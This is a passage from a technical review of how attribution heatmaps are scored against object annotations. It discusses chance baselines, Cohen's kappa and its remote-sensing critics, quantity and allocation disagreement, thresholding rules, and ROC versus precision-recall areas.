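| Over 35% | 16 | −0.160 | −0.238 to −0.093 |

The ensemble has a clear lead only on edits of 1–5%. That result needs some caution because 78 of the 101 edits in this group came from one image generator that often made changes outside the requested region. Across all its edits, a median of 34.5% of the changed area lay outside the target. Even so, the overall tie depends on the mix of edit sizes, and a benchmark with more small edits would favour the ensemble.

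### Why noise scored so low in the pointing game

Noise should get the same average score in the pointing game as on relevance mass, because both have the same chance level. In this test it scored 0.168 on relevance mass but only 0.075 in the pointing game, which is 15 hits in 200 photographs when about 34 would be expected. This is unlikely to be luck, because the shortfall is about 3.5 standard deviations and the run with 368 edits gave almost the same scores, 0.172 on relevance mass and 0.068 in the pointing game.

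The appendix describes the control as a random map "with a fixed seed". If the software restarts its random number generator for every photograph, it produces the same noise each time, and the peak is always in the same place. The pointing score then measures how often an edit covers that one spot, and a spot away from the middle would get few hits. The other two scores use many pixels, so one unlucky position hardly affects them. The paper doesn't discuss the gap, so this explanation is a guess. *READ* has a smaller gap in the same direction, where noise scores 0.44 in the pointing game and 0.49 on relevance mass.

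Whatever the cause, the chance level in this pointing game is probably closer to 0.17 than to the published noise score of 0.075. Layer-CAM (0.080) and a version of Grad-CAM (0.098) score above the published figure but well below 0.17, and integrated gradients matches 0.17. Researchers can avoid the problem by drawing new noise for every image and averaging over many draws, or by calculating the chance level from the target sizes.

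### Can a control be too strong?

Kuturin and colleagues cite a 2025 *Scientific Reports* study by Skliarov and colleagues in which several methods beat a random baseline on photographs of objects, even after correction for multiple comparisons. This is compatible with Kuturin and colleagues' own localization results, where most methods also beat noise. On ordinary photographs and videos, the centre is a hard baseline, but some methods in Fong and colleagues' tables and in *READ* beat it by 20 points or more, which makes them stronger counterexamples.

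A method can also tie with the blob because its map is accurate. If a classifier has learned from centred photographs to rely mainly on the middle of the frame, an accurate map of what it uses will look like a central blob. The benchmark can't distinguish that map from a guess, but the tie doesn't show that the map is wrong. Subtracting the blob's score, or shuffling, would remove credit for correctly showing what the model uses.

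Kuturin and colleagues' detector has a centre preference of this kind built in, because its software crops each photograph to a central square. The researchers initially stretched every map over the whole frame by mistake. When they confined the maps to the square, the relevance mass of noise rose from 0.124 to 0.172, because the edits cluster there. The weakest reasonable null for this detector is therefore noise inside the square, so that a method gets no credit just for staying within it.

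Experiments on a model are needed to tell whether it relies on the centre of the area it sees. *READ* revealed and hid image patches in the order given by each map. On one of the three video collections, the central blob scored 0.101 on this test and noise scored −0.031, so the middle of the frame affected the model's output. On fully synthetic images, Kuturin and colleagues' detector showed no such reliance, since deleting the centre changed its output less than deleting random regions did. The blob is a demanding but fair control for that detector, while part of the blob's score on the video model may reflect what that model uses.

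Testing on off-centre targets makes the centred blob easier to beat. But if a model relies on the middle of the image wherever the target is, an accurate map of that model would highlight the centre, miss the target and score below chance.

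## Does kappa remove chance, and what did remote sensing propose instead?

Researchers can use Cohen's kappa to calculate a chance level from the confusion table, without running a control map. The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to measure how well two judges agree when they sort the same cases into categories. In the early 1980s it spread to remote sensing, where researchers classify the pixels of satellite images as forest, water and so on, and check the result against reference data. With two classes, their confusion table has the same four cells as the one for an attribution map. Remote sensing researchers have argued for decades over whether kappa improves on the plain scores.

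### What kappa subtracts

Kappa starts from accuracy, subtracts the accuracy expected by chance, then divides by the most that any map could gain above chance:

kappa = (accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy)

The chance accuracy is the average accuracy of random scatter, *tq* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *q*), so it depends only on the table's totals. Kappa is therefore 1 for a perfect map, 0 on average for random scatter at any flagged fraction, and negative for a map with fewer hits than random scatter.

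The example map, with 200 of its 400 flags on the object, has an accuracy of 0.96 and a chance accuracy of 0.9232, so its kappa is 0.0368 / 0.0768, or 0.48. The blank map has the same accuracy, but its chance accuracy is also 0.96, so its kappa is 0. A map that flags everything also has a kappa of 0, whereas its IoU equals the target size.

The formula for kappa simplifies to 2(TP − *tq*) / (*t* + *q* − 2*tq*), where TP is the share of all pixels that are true positives. The numerator is twice the amount by which TP exceeds *tq*, the share expected from random placement.

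Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it still cannot reach 1 when the flagged area and the target differ in size. The table below uses the earlier example of a method that always flags 20% of the image and gets an IoU of 0.2 on three targets of different sizes. The last column uses a variant of kappa from *Quantification Error Versus Location Error in Comparison of Categorical Maps* (Pontius, 2000), which divides the map's gain over chance by the largest gain possible with the same flagged fraction.

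| Target size | Kappa | Highest possible kappa | Kappa for location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.17 |

On the smallest target, the method achieved about four fifths of the kappa its flagged fraction allowed, although the kappa itself, 0.28, looks weak. Kappa for location corrects for both chance and this ceiling. Rescaling accuracy, precision, recall or F1 between its chance level and its ceiling gives the same value, because each rises linearly with the number of hits when the sizes of the target and the flagged set are fixed.

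### Why map-makers adopted it

Map-makers knew that plain accuracy could mislead. Foody (2020), in *Explaining the unsuitability of the kappa coefficient in the assessment and comparison*, gives the standard example of land-cover change, which is usually rare. A map that marks every pixel as unchanged, the equivalent of the blank map, can therefore have high accuracy, but its kappa is always 0.

Kappa's promoters also claimed that it used every cell of the confusion table, that removing chance made tables with different classes comparable, and that researchers could test whether two kappas differed significantly. Jiang and Liu (2011), in *On Chance-Adjusted Measures for Accuracy Assessment in Remote Sensing Image Classification*, reject the first claim because the formula uses only the correct cells and the row and column totals. Their objection matters for maps with many classes, but with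 two classes the totals and the accuracy determine all four cells. The third claim is true, but as Foody points out, researchers can also test whether two plain accuracies differ significantly.

Verbal scales for interpreting kappa added to its appeal, though they don't agree with each other. The example map's kappa of 0.48 is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's 1977 scale and "good" on Fleiss's 1981 scale, both of which Jiang and Liu print. Landis and Koch described their divisions as arbitrary.

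### Three maps with 95% accuracy

In *Death to Kappa*, Pontius and Millones (2011) examined five versions of kappa and concluded that these were useless, misleading or flawed for the remote-sensing applications they had seen. Much of their criticism was about using randomness as a baseline. The conclusion was a reversal for Pontius, who had derived some of these versions himself in 2000.

Foody made the case again nine years later with small numerical examples, in the hope that they would succeed where theoretical arguments had failed. Each of these three tables covers 1,000 cases:

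| | TP | FP | FN | TN | Accuracy | Kappa | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First map | 475 | 50 | 0 | 475 | 95.0% | 0.900 | 0.95 |
| Second map | 0 | 25 | 25 | 950 | 95.0% | −0.026 | 0 |
| Third map | 40 | 47 | 2 | 911 | 95.1% | 0.597 | 0.62 |

The first two maps have the highest and lowest kappa possible at 95% accuracy, and between them they span the whole Landis and Koch scale. The third map classifies at least 95% of each class correctly, which Foody considers a demanding standard, yet its kappa counts as only moderate agreement. (He prints 0.592 for this map, but the counts give 0.597, which is also the midpoint of his confidence interval.)

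These tables are less damaging for an overlap benchmark than they look. The second map misses every target case, so a score near zero is right, and Foody concedes that such a score could usefully reveal a poor classification. The third map finds 40 of the 42 target cases, but 47 of its 87 flags are wrong. A researcher would probably not call an attribution map very accurate if more than half of its flagged area were off the object.

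The same spread appears on a single image. With the 400-pixel object, a map with 96% accuracy can have any kappa from 0 to 0.65. The blank map has a kappa of 0, and a map that covers the whole object plus 400 background pixels has a kappa of 0.65. The variation in kappa is useful here because both maps have the same accuracy.

A harder problem for kappa is its dependence on target size, or prevalence. Foody imagines a classifier that correctly labels 90% of the target and 90% of the background, and applies it where the target is common and where it is rare. These are the scores that follow:

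| Target size | Precision | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The classifier makes errors at the same rates throughout, but kappa falls from 0.80 to 0.14. Equally able methods would therefore get lower kappas on a benchmark with small objects than on one with large objects, so kappas from the two aren't comparable, even though kappa subtracts chance agreement.

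Whether this fall in kappa is a flaw depends on what "equal ability" means. At a target size of 0.01, 11 of every 12 flagged pixels are wrong, because a 10% error rate on the large background wrongly flags far more pixels than the small object contains. Kappa reflects this, unlike the two error rates. But a reader who doesn't know the target size can't tell whether a low kappa comes from a poor method or a small target.

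### Quantity and allocation disagreement

Pontius's replacement for kappa came out of his work on land-use models. He tested one that predicted where new housing would appear in the Ipswich watershed in Massachusetts between 1985 and 1991. The model predicted new housing on 8% of the land, but it appeared on only 2%. Its map was 91% correct and had a kappa of 0.12.

Pontius argued that the low kappa of 0.12 hid two separate problems, predicting too much housing and putting it in the wrong places. The first caused six of the nine percentage points of error, and better placement could have removed only about three. He also objected that the low kappa made the map look poor when 91% of it was right. This objection is weaker, because a map predicting no new housing would have been 98% correct.

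The 2011 proposal dropped kappa but kept the split between quantity disagreement and allocation disagreement. Quantity disagreement is the error that comes from flagging the wrong number of pixels, and it would remain even if the flags were placed as well as possible. Allocation disagreement is the rest of the error, which comes from putting flags in the wrong places.

Pontius's slides *Best Practices for Classification Accuracy Metrics* include a ten-pixel example of how to calculate quantity disagreement and allocation disagreement. The map has one true positive, two false positives and three false negatives. It flags three pixels but the target contains four, so at least one error would remain wherever the flags were placed, and quantity disagreement is 10%. Moving the two false positives onto missed target pixels would correct four pixels, two background and two target, so allocation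 disagreement is 40%.

In general, the flagged set contains TP + FP pixels and the target contains TP + FN. The difference between these totals is |FP − FN|. Each remaining false positive pairs with a false negative, and swapping the two corrects two pixels. With *N* pixels in all, this gives:

quantity disagreement = |FP − FN| / *N*

allocation disagreement = 2 × min(FP, FN) / *N*

The two add up to (FP + FN) / *N*, the total error, which is 1 minus accuracy. *An Exploration of Some Pitfalls of Thematic Map Assessment* (2018) notes that later work divides allocation disagreement into "exchange" and "shift". That division is useful only for maps with more than two classes.

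The first of Foody's three maps has 5% quantity disagreement and no allocation disagreement, and the second has the reverse. The third has 4.5% quantity disagreement and 0.4% allocation disagreement. Reporting the two components separately distinguishes the first two maps, which have the same plain accuracy, and shows that the third map's main fault is flagging too much.

However, the first and third maps now look almost the same, with an error of about 5% that is nearly all quantity disagreement, even though nine out of ten flags are right on the first map and fewer than half are right on the third. The disagreement measures divide by the whole image, so they don't show how large the error is compared with the target.

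### Two maps with the same IoU

To apply this to attribution, suppose map A flags 1,200 pixels, including all 400 pixels of the object in the running example. Map B, the map used earlier, flags 400 pixels, 200 of them on the object. The table also includes a blank map and the average result of flagging 400 pixels at random.

| Map | TP | FP | FN | IoU | Kappa | Quantity | Allocation | Total error |
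|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 800 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 8% | 0 | 8% |
| B | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0 | 4% | 4% |
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 400 | 0 | 0 | 4% | 0 | 4% |
| Random scatter | 16 | 384 | 384 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 7.7% | 7.7% |

IoU and kappa show no meaningful difference between A and B, but the maps fail in different ways, which matters to a researcher trying to improve a method. Map A's error is all quantity, so a stricter threshold might fix it if the map scores the object's pixels above the other 800. Map B already flags the right number of pixels, so changing the threshold alone can't correct it.

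But the total error is useless for ranking maps on targets this small. Map B ties with the blank map, and map A does worse than random scatter even though it found the whole object. Each flagged pixel on the object removes an error and each one off it adds an error, so a map does better than the blank map only if its precision is above 0.5, and worse if its precision is below 0.5.

Land-change researchers face the same difficulty. Pontius reports that 12 of 13 modelling applications produced more error than correctly predicted change. He also shows two maps that accuracy and kappa rank in opposite orders, and a one-class map that is more accurate than either. He responds by asking what the map is for. If it is meant to estimate the amount of forest, a map with no quantity disagreement is perfect even if it puts the forest in the wrong places.

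Few people would use an attribution map to estimate an object's area, and the benchmark often sets the flagged fraction, whatever the method. If a benchmark flags the top 25% of every map, as *READ* does for its overlap score, quantity disagreement on the 400-pixel object is 21% for every method. Only allocation disagreement can then vary, and it ranks the methods by their number of hits, as recall does.

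The split is more informative when each method sets its own threshold, or when researchers evaluate one map at many thresholds. For that purpose, Pontius recommends the total operating characteristic, a curve that shows all four cells of the table at every threshold.

### Kappa turns into F1 as the background grows

For two classes, Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, write kappa directly in terms of the four cells. In the notation used here, their formula is:

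kappa = 2(TP × TN − FP × FN) / [(TP + FP)(FP + TN) + (TP + FN)(FN + TN)]

Adding background that the map correctly leaves unflagged increases only TN. Once TN is much larger than the other cells, the terms in kappa without TN hardly matter, and TN cancels from the numerator and denominator, leaving 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which is F1. Kappa always approaches this limit from below, because the terms without TN can only reduce the numerator or increase the denominator.

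A table from *An Exploration of Some Pitfalls of Thematic Map Assessment* shows how quickly this happens. Of 500 sample points, only nine are urban on the map or in the reference data. Four are urban in both, and the other five are errors. Accuracy is 99.0%, but without the 491 true negatives it drops to 44.4%, which is the IoU. Kappa is 0.610, and F1 is 0.615.

Maps A and B behave the same way if the image around them changes while the object and the flags stay put:

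| Image size | Kappa, map A | Kappa, map B | F1, both maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 50 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 100 × 100 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 200 × 200 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Cropping the picture to the middle 50 × 50 pixels therefore lowers both maps' kappas and opens a gap between them. The drop is reasonable because 200 hits exceed chance by less after cropping. Four hundred random flags would hit the object 64 times in the cropped image and 16 times in the original. IoU and F1 stay the same, even though their chance levels also rise.

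Kappa depends on how much background the images include, which benchmark designers decide. Padding every image with a plain border that no method flags would raise all the kappas without any method improving. Kappas from two benchmarks with the same objects but different crops therefore can't be compared directly.

On small targets, kappa gives almost no information beyond F1. *Improving Knot Prediction in Wood Logs with Longitudinal Feature Propagation* (2023) reports both, calling F1 the Dice score, and recommends kappa because it accounts for chance agreement when one class is much rarer. The knots are very sparse in these images, so the two scores should nearly coincide. They should also nearly coincide for neuron descriptions that name rare concepts.

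*Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) notes that some critics of kappa have proposed replacing it with F1 in medical settings. It treats an F1 of about 0.5 as neutral and rescales the score so that this value becomes zero. That neutral value would be too high for small targets. Map B has an F1 of 0.5, but random scatter of the same size averages 0.04.

### Which kind of guessing should the formula assume?

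Another criticism is that chance agreement matters but kappa overestimates it. Foody (1992) made this argument in *On the Compensation for Chance Agreement in Image Classification Accuracy Assessment*. An accurate map has roughly the right class totals because it is accurate, so a chance term calculated from those totals includes some real agreement.

He suggested using 1/*m* instead, where *m* is the number of classes, as Brennan and Prediger had proposed in 1981. On a map with four land-cover classes and an accuracy of 76.6%, the change lowered the chance term from 0.41 to 0.25 and raised the corrected score from 0.60 to 0.69.

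With two classes, the chance term is always 0.5, and the corrected score is twice the accuracy minus 1. This correction fails badly on small targets. In the running example, map B and the blank map both get 0.92, random scatter gets 0.85, and map A gets 0.84. The correction ranks maps in the same order as plain accuracy, so it keeps accuracy's bias towards maps that flag very little.

Jiang and Liu describe a related objection, that the reasoning behind kappa is circular. The chance term assumes totals fixed in advance, while a real map's totals result from the classification. The objection doesn't apply if the benchmark sets the flagged fraction before scoring, because both totals are then known beforehand, but it still applies if each method chooses its own threshold.

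*Measuring Agreement Using Guessing Models and Knowledge Coefficients* (Moss, 2023) offers a way to choose between chance terms. In its models, a judge either knows the right category for a case or guesses, and the aim is to recover the share of agreement that comes from knowledge. The right chance term is 1/*m* if judges guess all *m* categories equally often, and kappa's if they guess each category as often as it truly occurs.

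Moss found that the 1/*m* version typically performed best in simulations of human judges. With two categories, this version sets the chance of flagging a pixel at one half. But a thresholded attribution map with no information about a pixel would flag it with a probability equal to the fraction of pixels flagged overall, which may be 4% or 25%.

A benchmark also differs from a panel of judges in that one of its two sets of labels is an answer key, which can be treated as always right in these models. Suppose the map labels a share *s* of the pixels correctly without guessing and flags a fraction *g* of the others at random. Its recall is then *s* + (1 − *s*)*g*, because it flags all the target pixels it labels without guessing and a fraction *g* of the other target pixels. Its false-positive rate, the share of the background it flags, is (1 − *s*)*g*, so recall minus the false-positive rate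 equals *s*.

So under this model, recall minus the false-positive rate is the correct measure of knowledge, whatever the target size or guessing rate. Foody mentions this index under the name Youden's J, and it is also called the true skill statistic. Random scatter, the blank map and the map that flags everything all have a J of zero. In the prevalence example, where kappa fell from 0.80 to 0.14, J is 0.80 on all four targets.

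The drawback of this stability is that J penalizes false positives very little when the target is small. J is 0.48 for map B but 0.92 for map A, which flagged three times the object's area. Map A's 800 false positives barely lower its J because they are only 8% of the background. J can show that a map has information about where the object is, but on small targets it can't show whether most of the flagged region lies on the object. The model behind J also fits attribution maps poorly, because their right and wrong pixels come in patches and not one at a time.

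### Continued use and the defenders

A 2019 review that Foody cites found that half of the relevant remote-sensing papers published after *Death to Kappa* still reported kappa. In *A Call to Interpret Disagreement Components during Classification Assessment*, Pontius, Francis and Millones (2025) examined 200 articles that cited *Death to Kappa*. A quarter followed both of its recommendations, to drop kappa and to report the two disagreements. A quarter only dropped kappa, a quarter only reported the disagreements, and the rest did neither.

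Citing the paper evidently does not mean accepting it. Pontius quotes a 2021 article that cites the paper to support the claim that kappa "has proved to be an excellent statistical parameter".

People still use kappa partly out of habit. Image-processing software calculates it automatically, and teaching material still presents it as standard. *Accuracy Assessment*, a university textbook chapter, makes it the last step of its procedure. The University of Twente's *Kappa statistics* page defines it as a measure of overall accuracy that allows for random class assignment. Foody rejects that definition because kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and two maps with the same accuracy can have very different kappas.

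Some researchers defend kappa. *Predicting student outcomes using digital logs of learning behaviors* (2022) recommends it when one class is rare, because it compares a classifier with one that labels cases at random. Delgado and Tibau summarize the views of several defenders from medicine and psychology, who hold that kappa is informative if readers also see the table's totals, and that it is better than raw agreement despite its faults. The running example supports the second claim for small targets.

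Delgado and Tibau also argue that kappa can rank classifiers wrongly, since a worse classifier sometimes gets a higher kappa. They judge which classifier is worse partly by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the ordinary correlation between the map's yes-or-no labels and the target's. They are responding to a defence of kappa specific to machine learning, which is that clinicians may struggle to say what a kappa of 0.5 means, but researchers who compare classifiers on the same test data need only the ranking.

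For two classes, kappa and MCC always have the same sign, and they are equal when a map has as many false positives as false negatives. They can differ noticeably when nearly all the errors are of one type, as in map A. Map A's MCC is 0.55 and map B's is 0.48, so A ranks clearly higher by MCC, but B ranks slightly higher by kappa. Either ranking is defensible, and the choice depends on whether covering the whole object matters more than keeping the flagged region tight. Benchmark designers have to decide that before they pick an index.

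### Is chance agreement irrelevant?

Foody's main argument, beyond these technical faults, is that an accuracy assessment has no reason to correct for chance at all. A pixel's label is either right or wrong, and why it is right makes no difference to the map's user. Jiang and Liu report the same argument from Türk, who called labels that are correct by chance a windfall gain.

This argument is persuasive for land-cover maps. A forester who uses a map to find oak woodland is harmed by its errors, but is no worse off if the classifier labelled some of the woodland correctly by luck.

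An attribution benchmark is different because its answers are already known. Someone has drawn a box around the object, so researchers learn nothing new about the picture when a heatmap lands inside it. The score matters only as evidence of whether they can trust the method on cases where the answer is unknown. Hits that come from the size of the box don't provide that evidence, because any method would get them.

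Foody distinguishes the accuracy of a classification from the diagnostic ability of the classifier, and writes that assessing skill "require[s] a different type of analysis". His argument against correcting for chance therefore applies only to accuracy. Most overlap benchmarks are meant to assess skill, so his argument does not settle whether they should correct for chance.

The argument does apply to people who use heatmaps as an easy way to locate objects, for example to avoid drawing boxes by hand. They want to know how much of the output is wrong. Precision, recall and the two disagreements measure that directly, and subtracting chance agreement would only obscure it.

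Foody's other main objection, that kappa models chance badly, does apply to benchmarks. He argues that its random baseline is unlike real land cover, where neighbouring pixels tend to belong to the same class. Real attribution maps are also smooth, and often centred. If the 400-pixel object is a square in the middle of the frame, a round central blob of 400 pixels covers about 364 of the object's pixels and gets a kappa of about 0.91 without using any information from the model. A kappa above zero shows only that a map matches the object better than the same number of pixels flagged at random, which is the weakest of the controls.

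## How much does the threshold decide, and do threshold-free curves help?

Most overlap scores need each pixel to be either selected or not, but an attribution map gives every pixel a number. The threshold that turns these numbers into a selection sets the flagged fraction *q*, and so also sets the score's chance level and ceiling. A change of threshold can therefore look like an improvement in the method.

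### Five ways to set a threshold

The simplest rule is to use a fixed threshold. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) reports that papers on locating objects with heatmaps usually rescale each map so that its highest score is 1, then flag every pixel that scores at least 0.2. Under this rule, *q* depends on how the scores are spread. If a map is a bell-shaped blob, squaring its scores halves the flagged area without changing the order of the pixels.

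A top-percentage rule gives every map the same *q*, whatever the size of the target. *READ* flags the top 25% of frames when it tests whether a map finds the annotated step of an instructional video. Half of the noise score falls inside the step, so the steps must fill about half of the clip on average. For a step of that length, the chance IoU is 0.2 and the highest possible IoU is 0.5. The paper's own method scores about 0.24 and noise scores 0.17 to 0.18. This lead is small, but the highest possible score is only about 0.5.

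A third rule keeps the highest-scoring pixels until they hold a set share of the map's total score, such as half. At that share, it keeps half of the pixels in a flat map but only one in a map with a single spike. *READ* uses the number of pixels kept to measure how concentrated maps are, and its own method's maps are more concentrated than those of the other attribution methods. Used as a threshold, this rule would give *READ*'s method a smaller *q* and a lower chance IoU than the others.

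Researchers can also try many thresholds on the test data and keep the best, as Nguyen and colleagues did with 19. Finally, they can flag exactly as many pixels as the target contains.

| Rule | What determines *q* | Does squaring a map's positive scores change *q*? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | The spread of the map's scores | Yes |
| Top percentage | The benchmark | No |
| Share of the total score | The map's concentration | Yes |
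| Best value on the test data | The answer key, through the score | No, if the search is fine enough |
| As many pixels as the target | The target size | No |

### Flagging as many items as the target holds

If the flagged set is the same size as the target, there are as many false positives as false negatives. Quantity disagreement is then zero, and precision, recall and F1 share one value, *r*. Kappa reduces to (*r* − *t*) / (1 − *t*), which is precision rescaled so that random scatter scores 0 and a perfect map scores 1, whatever the target's size.

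Suh, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram*, applied this rule to heart traces. They trained a network to detect abnormal beats in recordings of about eight seconds, each with 2,049 data points. If the abnormal beats in a recording covered *n* points, they flagged the *n* points with the highest attribution scores and calculated IoU. They also ran the pointing game. These are some of the results:

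| Method | IoU | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.109 | 0.186 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.116 | 0.398 |
| LIME | 0.121 | 0.340 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.224 | 0.684 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.485 | 0.705 |

Judging by the random map's pointing score, abnormal beats cover about 19% of a recording. When *q* equals *t*, the chance IoU is about *t* / (2 − *t*), or 0.10 here, close to the random map's measured 0.109. KernelSHAP's highest point lands on an abnormal beat twice as often as chance, but its IoU is barely above the random map's. Integrated gradients nearly matches Grad-CAM in the pointing game but has less than half its IoU.

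These gaps show the rule's drawback. It marks a region as large as the target on every map, even if only a few of the map's scores stand out from the noise. Smooth maps such as Grad-CAM's probably benefit, because the points around a correct peak also score highly. The rule also takes the target's size from the ground truth, so the score doesn't measure whether a method could find that size itself.

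### How progress in object localization disappeared

Choe and colleagues showed how much thresholds and tuning can matter in a neighbouring field, weakly supervised object localization. Its methods train a classifier on images labelled only with the name of the object, then use the classifier's heatmap to find the object. Class activation mapping (CAM), the 2016 method that Grad-CAM builds on, often highlights only the most distinctive part of the object, such as a duck's head. Later methods tried to spread the heatmap over the whole object, for example by hiding patches of the image during training.

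The published scores rose steadily, from 49.4% to 62.3% on a set of bird photographs and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet. But the papers set their thresholds differently. One chose its threshold by looking at a few example maps, another used a grid search, and several chose settings by their scores on the test images. Even at the same threshold of 0.2, a more spread-out map marks a larger area, so its box can fit the object better even if the map ranks the pixels no better.

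Choe and colleagues tested CAM and five later methods on three networks and three image collections. To keep the comparison fair, they tuned every method on the same small set of images with known object locations, trying 30 random settings for each. On ImageNet and the bird photographs, they scored each method by the share of images in which the predicted box and the true one had an IoU of at least 0.5, using the best single threshold for that method. On OpenImages, which has pixel-level outlines, they used pixel average precision, which needs no threshold.

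Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, then extended the study. They averaged box accuracy over three IoU requirements (0.3, 0.5 and 0.7), switched the bird photographs to pixel-level outlines, and scored each network at the end of training instead of at its best moment. The table gives the average over all networks and collections in each version:

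| Method | First version | Extended version |
|---|---|---|
| CAM (2016) | 63.8 | 64.5 |
| Hide-and-Seek | 64.0 | 63.1 |
| ACoL | 62.9 | 60.8 |
| SPG | 62.7 | 63.6 |
| ADL | 63.7 | 62.7 |
| CutMix | 63.9 | 64.0 |
| Central blob | 52.3 | 50.5 |
| Model trained on the tuning images | 75.7 | 72.3 |

None of the later methods beats CAM by more than 0.2 points in the first version, and none beats it at all in the second. The central blob is only about 12 points behind CAM. On ImageNet, a centred square of fixed size passes the 0.5 test on 52.5% of the images, while CAM passes on 63.5%. The last row shows a model trained directly on the images the other methods used for tuning. It beats all of them, so the tuning images contained a lot of information about where objects are. Unequal access to such images could easily distort a comparison.

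Thresholds and tuning data are only part of the explanation. The earlier papers mostly counted a success only if the classifier also named the object correctly, and two of the later methods improved classification, by 2.8 and 2.3 points on average in the extended study. The networks were also trained for different lengths of time. The re-evaluation changed all of these factors at once, so it doesn't show how much of the apparent progress came from the threshold alone.

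Pixel average precision avoids choosing a single threshold, but it still depends on an arbitrary choice of how to rescale each map, because it pools the pixels of all images and applies each cut-off to the whole pool. For their main results, Choe and colleagues rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1. When they instead divided each map by its maximum, CAM's overall average rose from 64.5 to 65.7, a larger gain than any later method made over CAM in either version of the study.

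Some heatmaps would fail at every threshold. Choe and colleagues point out that water may be better evidence for "duck" than a duck's feet, since many duck photographs show water and few show feet. A heatmap that accurately reflects this evidence scores the water higher than the feet, so any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water.

The extended study also scored attribution methods on OpenImages. Integrated gradients averaged 57.5 and the plain gradient averaged 54.8, which put both below CAM at 60.5 but above the central blob at 46.7. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, scored slightly below the blob. The researchers blurred all the gradient maps heavily because blurring raised the maps' scores on the tuning images. Blurring makes a noisy map more like a blob, so part of a gradient map's lead over noise in such a test may come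 from the blur.

Choe and colleagues recommended scores that don't depend on a threshold. Attribution benchmarks from 2026 follow this advice only in part. Kuturin and colleagues used pixel average precision, but *READ* still uses its top-25% rule for IoU.

### From one threshold to a curve

Map B in the running example flags 400 pixels, 200 of them on the 400-pixel object. Those 400 pixels are only one cut through a ranking of all 10,000. Suppose that other cuts through the same ranking give these counts:

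| Pixels flagged | On the object | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 0.20 | 0.002 | 0.80 |
| 400 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.021 | 0.50 |
| 1,200 | 300 | 0.75 | 0.094 | 0.25 |
| 2,500 | 360 | 0.90 | 0.223 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 400 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.04 |

The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate. It starts at (0, 0), where the threshold is so high that the map flags nothing, and ends at (1, 1), where the map flags everything. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives an area under the curve (ROC AUC) of 0.90. The ROC AUC is the probability that a random pixel on the object scores higher than a random pixel off it.

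The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall for the same cuts, and the area under it is the AUPRC. Davis and Goadrich (2006) prove in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* that this curve and the ROC curve contain the same confusion tables, apart from cuts with no hits.

Joining the points on a precision-recall curve with straight lines gives the wrong area, because precision doesn't change linearly with recall between two cuts. If the hits between cuts are spread evenly through the ranking, the true area in the example is 0.45, but straight lines give 0.49. The step formula that Choe and colleagues use multiplies the precision at each cut by the recall gained there, and gives 0.40 with only these five cuts. The three results converge with thousands of cuts, but a map with few distinct scores, such as one built from superpixels, may have only a few dozen.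 Davis and Goadrich give an extreme case with a single cut at a recall of 0.02 and a precision of 1, where straight lines give an area of 0.50 instead of the correct 0.031.

### The chance levels of the two areas

Random scatter flags the same share of the object as of the background, so its recall equals its false-positive rate at every cut. Its ROC curve is therefore the diagonal, and its ROC AUC is 0.5 whatever the target's size. Its precision is *t* at every cut, so its precision-recall curve is a flat line at height *t* and its AUPRC is about *t*. The example map has an AUPRC of 0.45, against a chance level of 0.04.

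On a coarse grid, the chance level of average precision is noticeably higher than *t*. With ten target cells among 50, a random ranking averages 0.26, not 0.20, because a lucky hit near the top of a short list raises precision a lot. Benchmarks with few items should use the exact average, which for *P* target items among *N* is

(*P* − 1) / (*N* − 1) + (*N* − *P*) × *H* / (*N*(*N* − 1)),

where *H* = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*.

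ROC AUC has the same chance level at every target size, but the same score can correspond to very different precision. Suppose the object covers 1% of a 10,000-pixel image, and a map with a single threshold flags 90% of the object and 5% of the background. Its ROC AUC is 0.925. The map has flagged 90 of the 100 object pixels but also 495 of the 9,900 background pixels, so most of the highlighted region is off the object and precision is 15% (90 / 585). If the object covered half of the image, the same two rates would give the same ROC AUC but a precision of 95%.

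*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) makes this argument with 20 cases. A classifier with a recall of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.4 has a precision of 0.6 when ten of the cases are positive, but 0.33 when five are. Accuracy is 0.6 both times, so the weaker result shows only in precision and scores based on it.

AUPRC shows this too, but its chance level depends on the target's size. An AUPRC of 0.3 is far above chance for a target that covers 1% of the image, but no better than chance for one that covers 30%. Averaging AUPRC over images with different target sizes therefore mixes scores with different chance levels, as averaging precision does.

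### Which area suits small targets?

Ecologists ran into the size problem with maps of where species live. Lobo and colleagues objected in 2008 that a larger study area can raise ROC AUC by adding places where the species obviously doesn't occur. Adding a plain border that doubles the image's width and height has the same effect on the example map. If all 30,000 new background pixels rank below the object, ROC AUC rises from 0.90 to 0.975.

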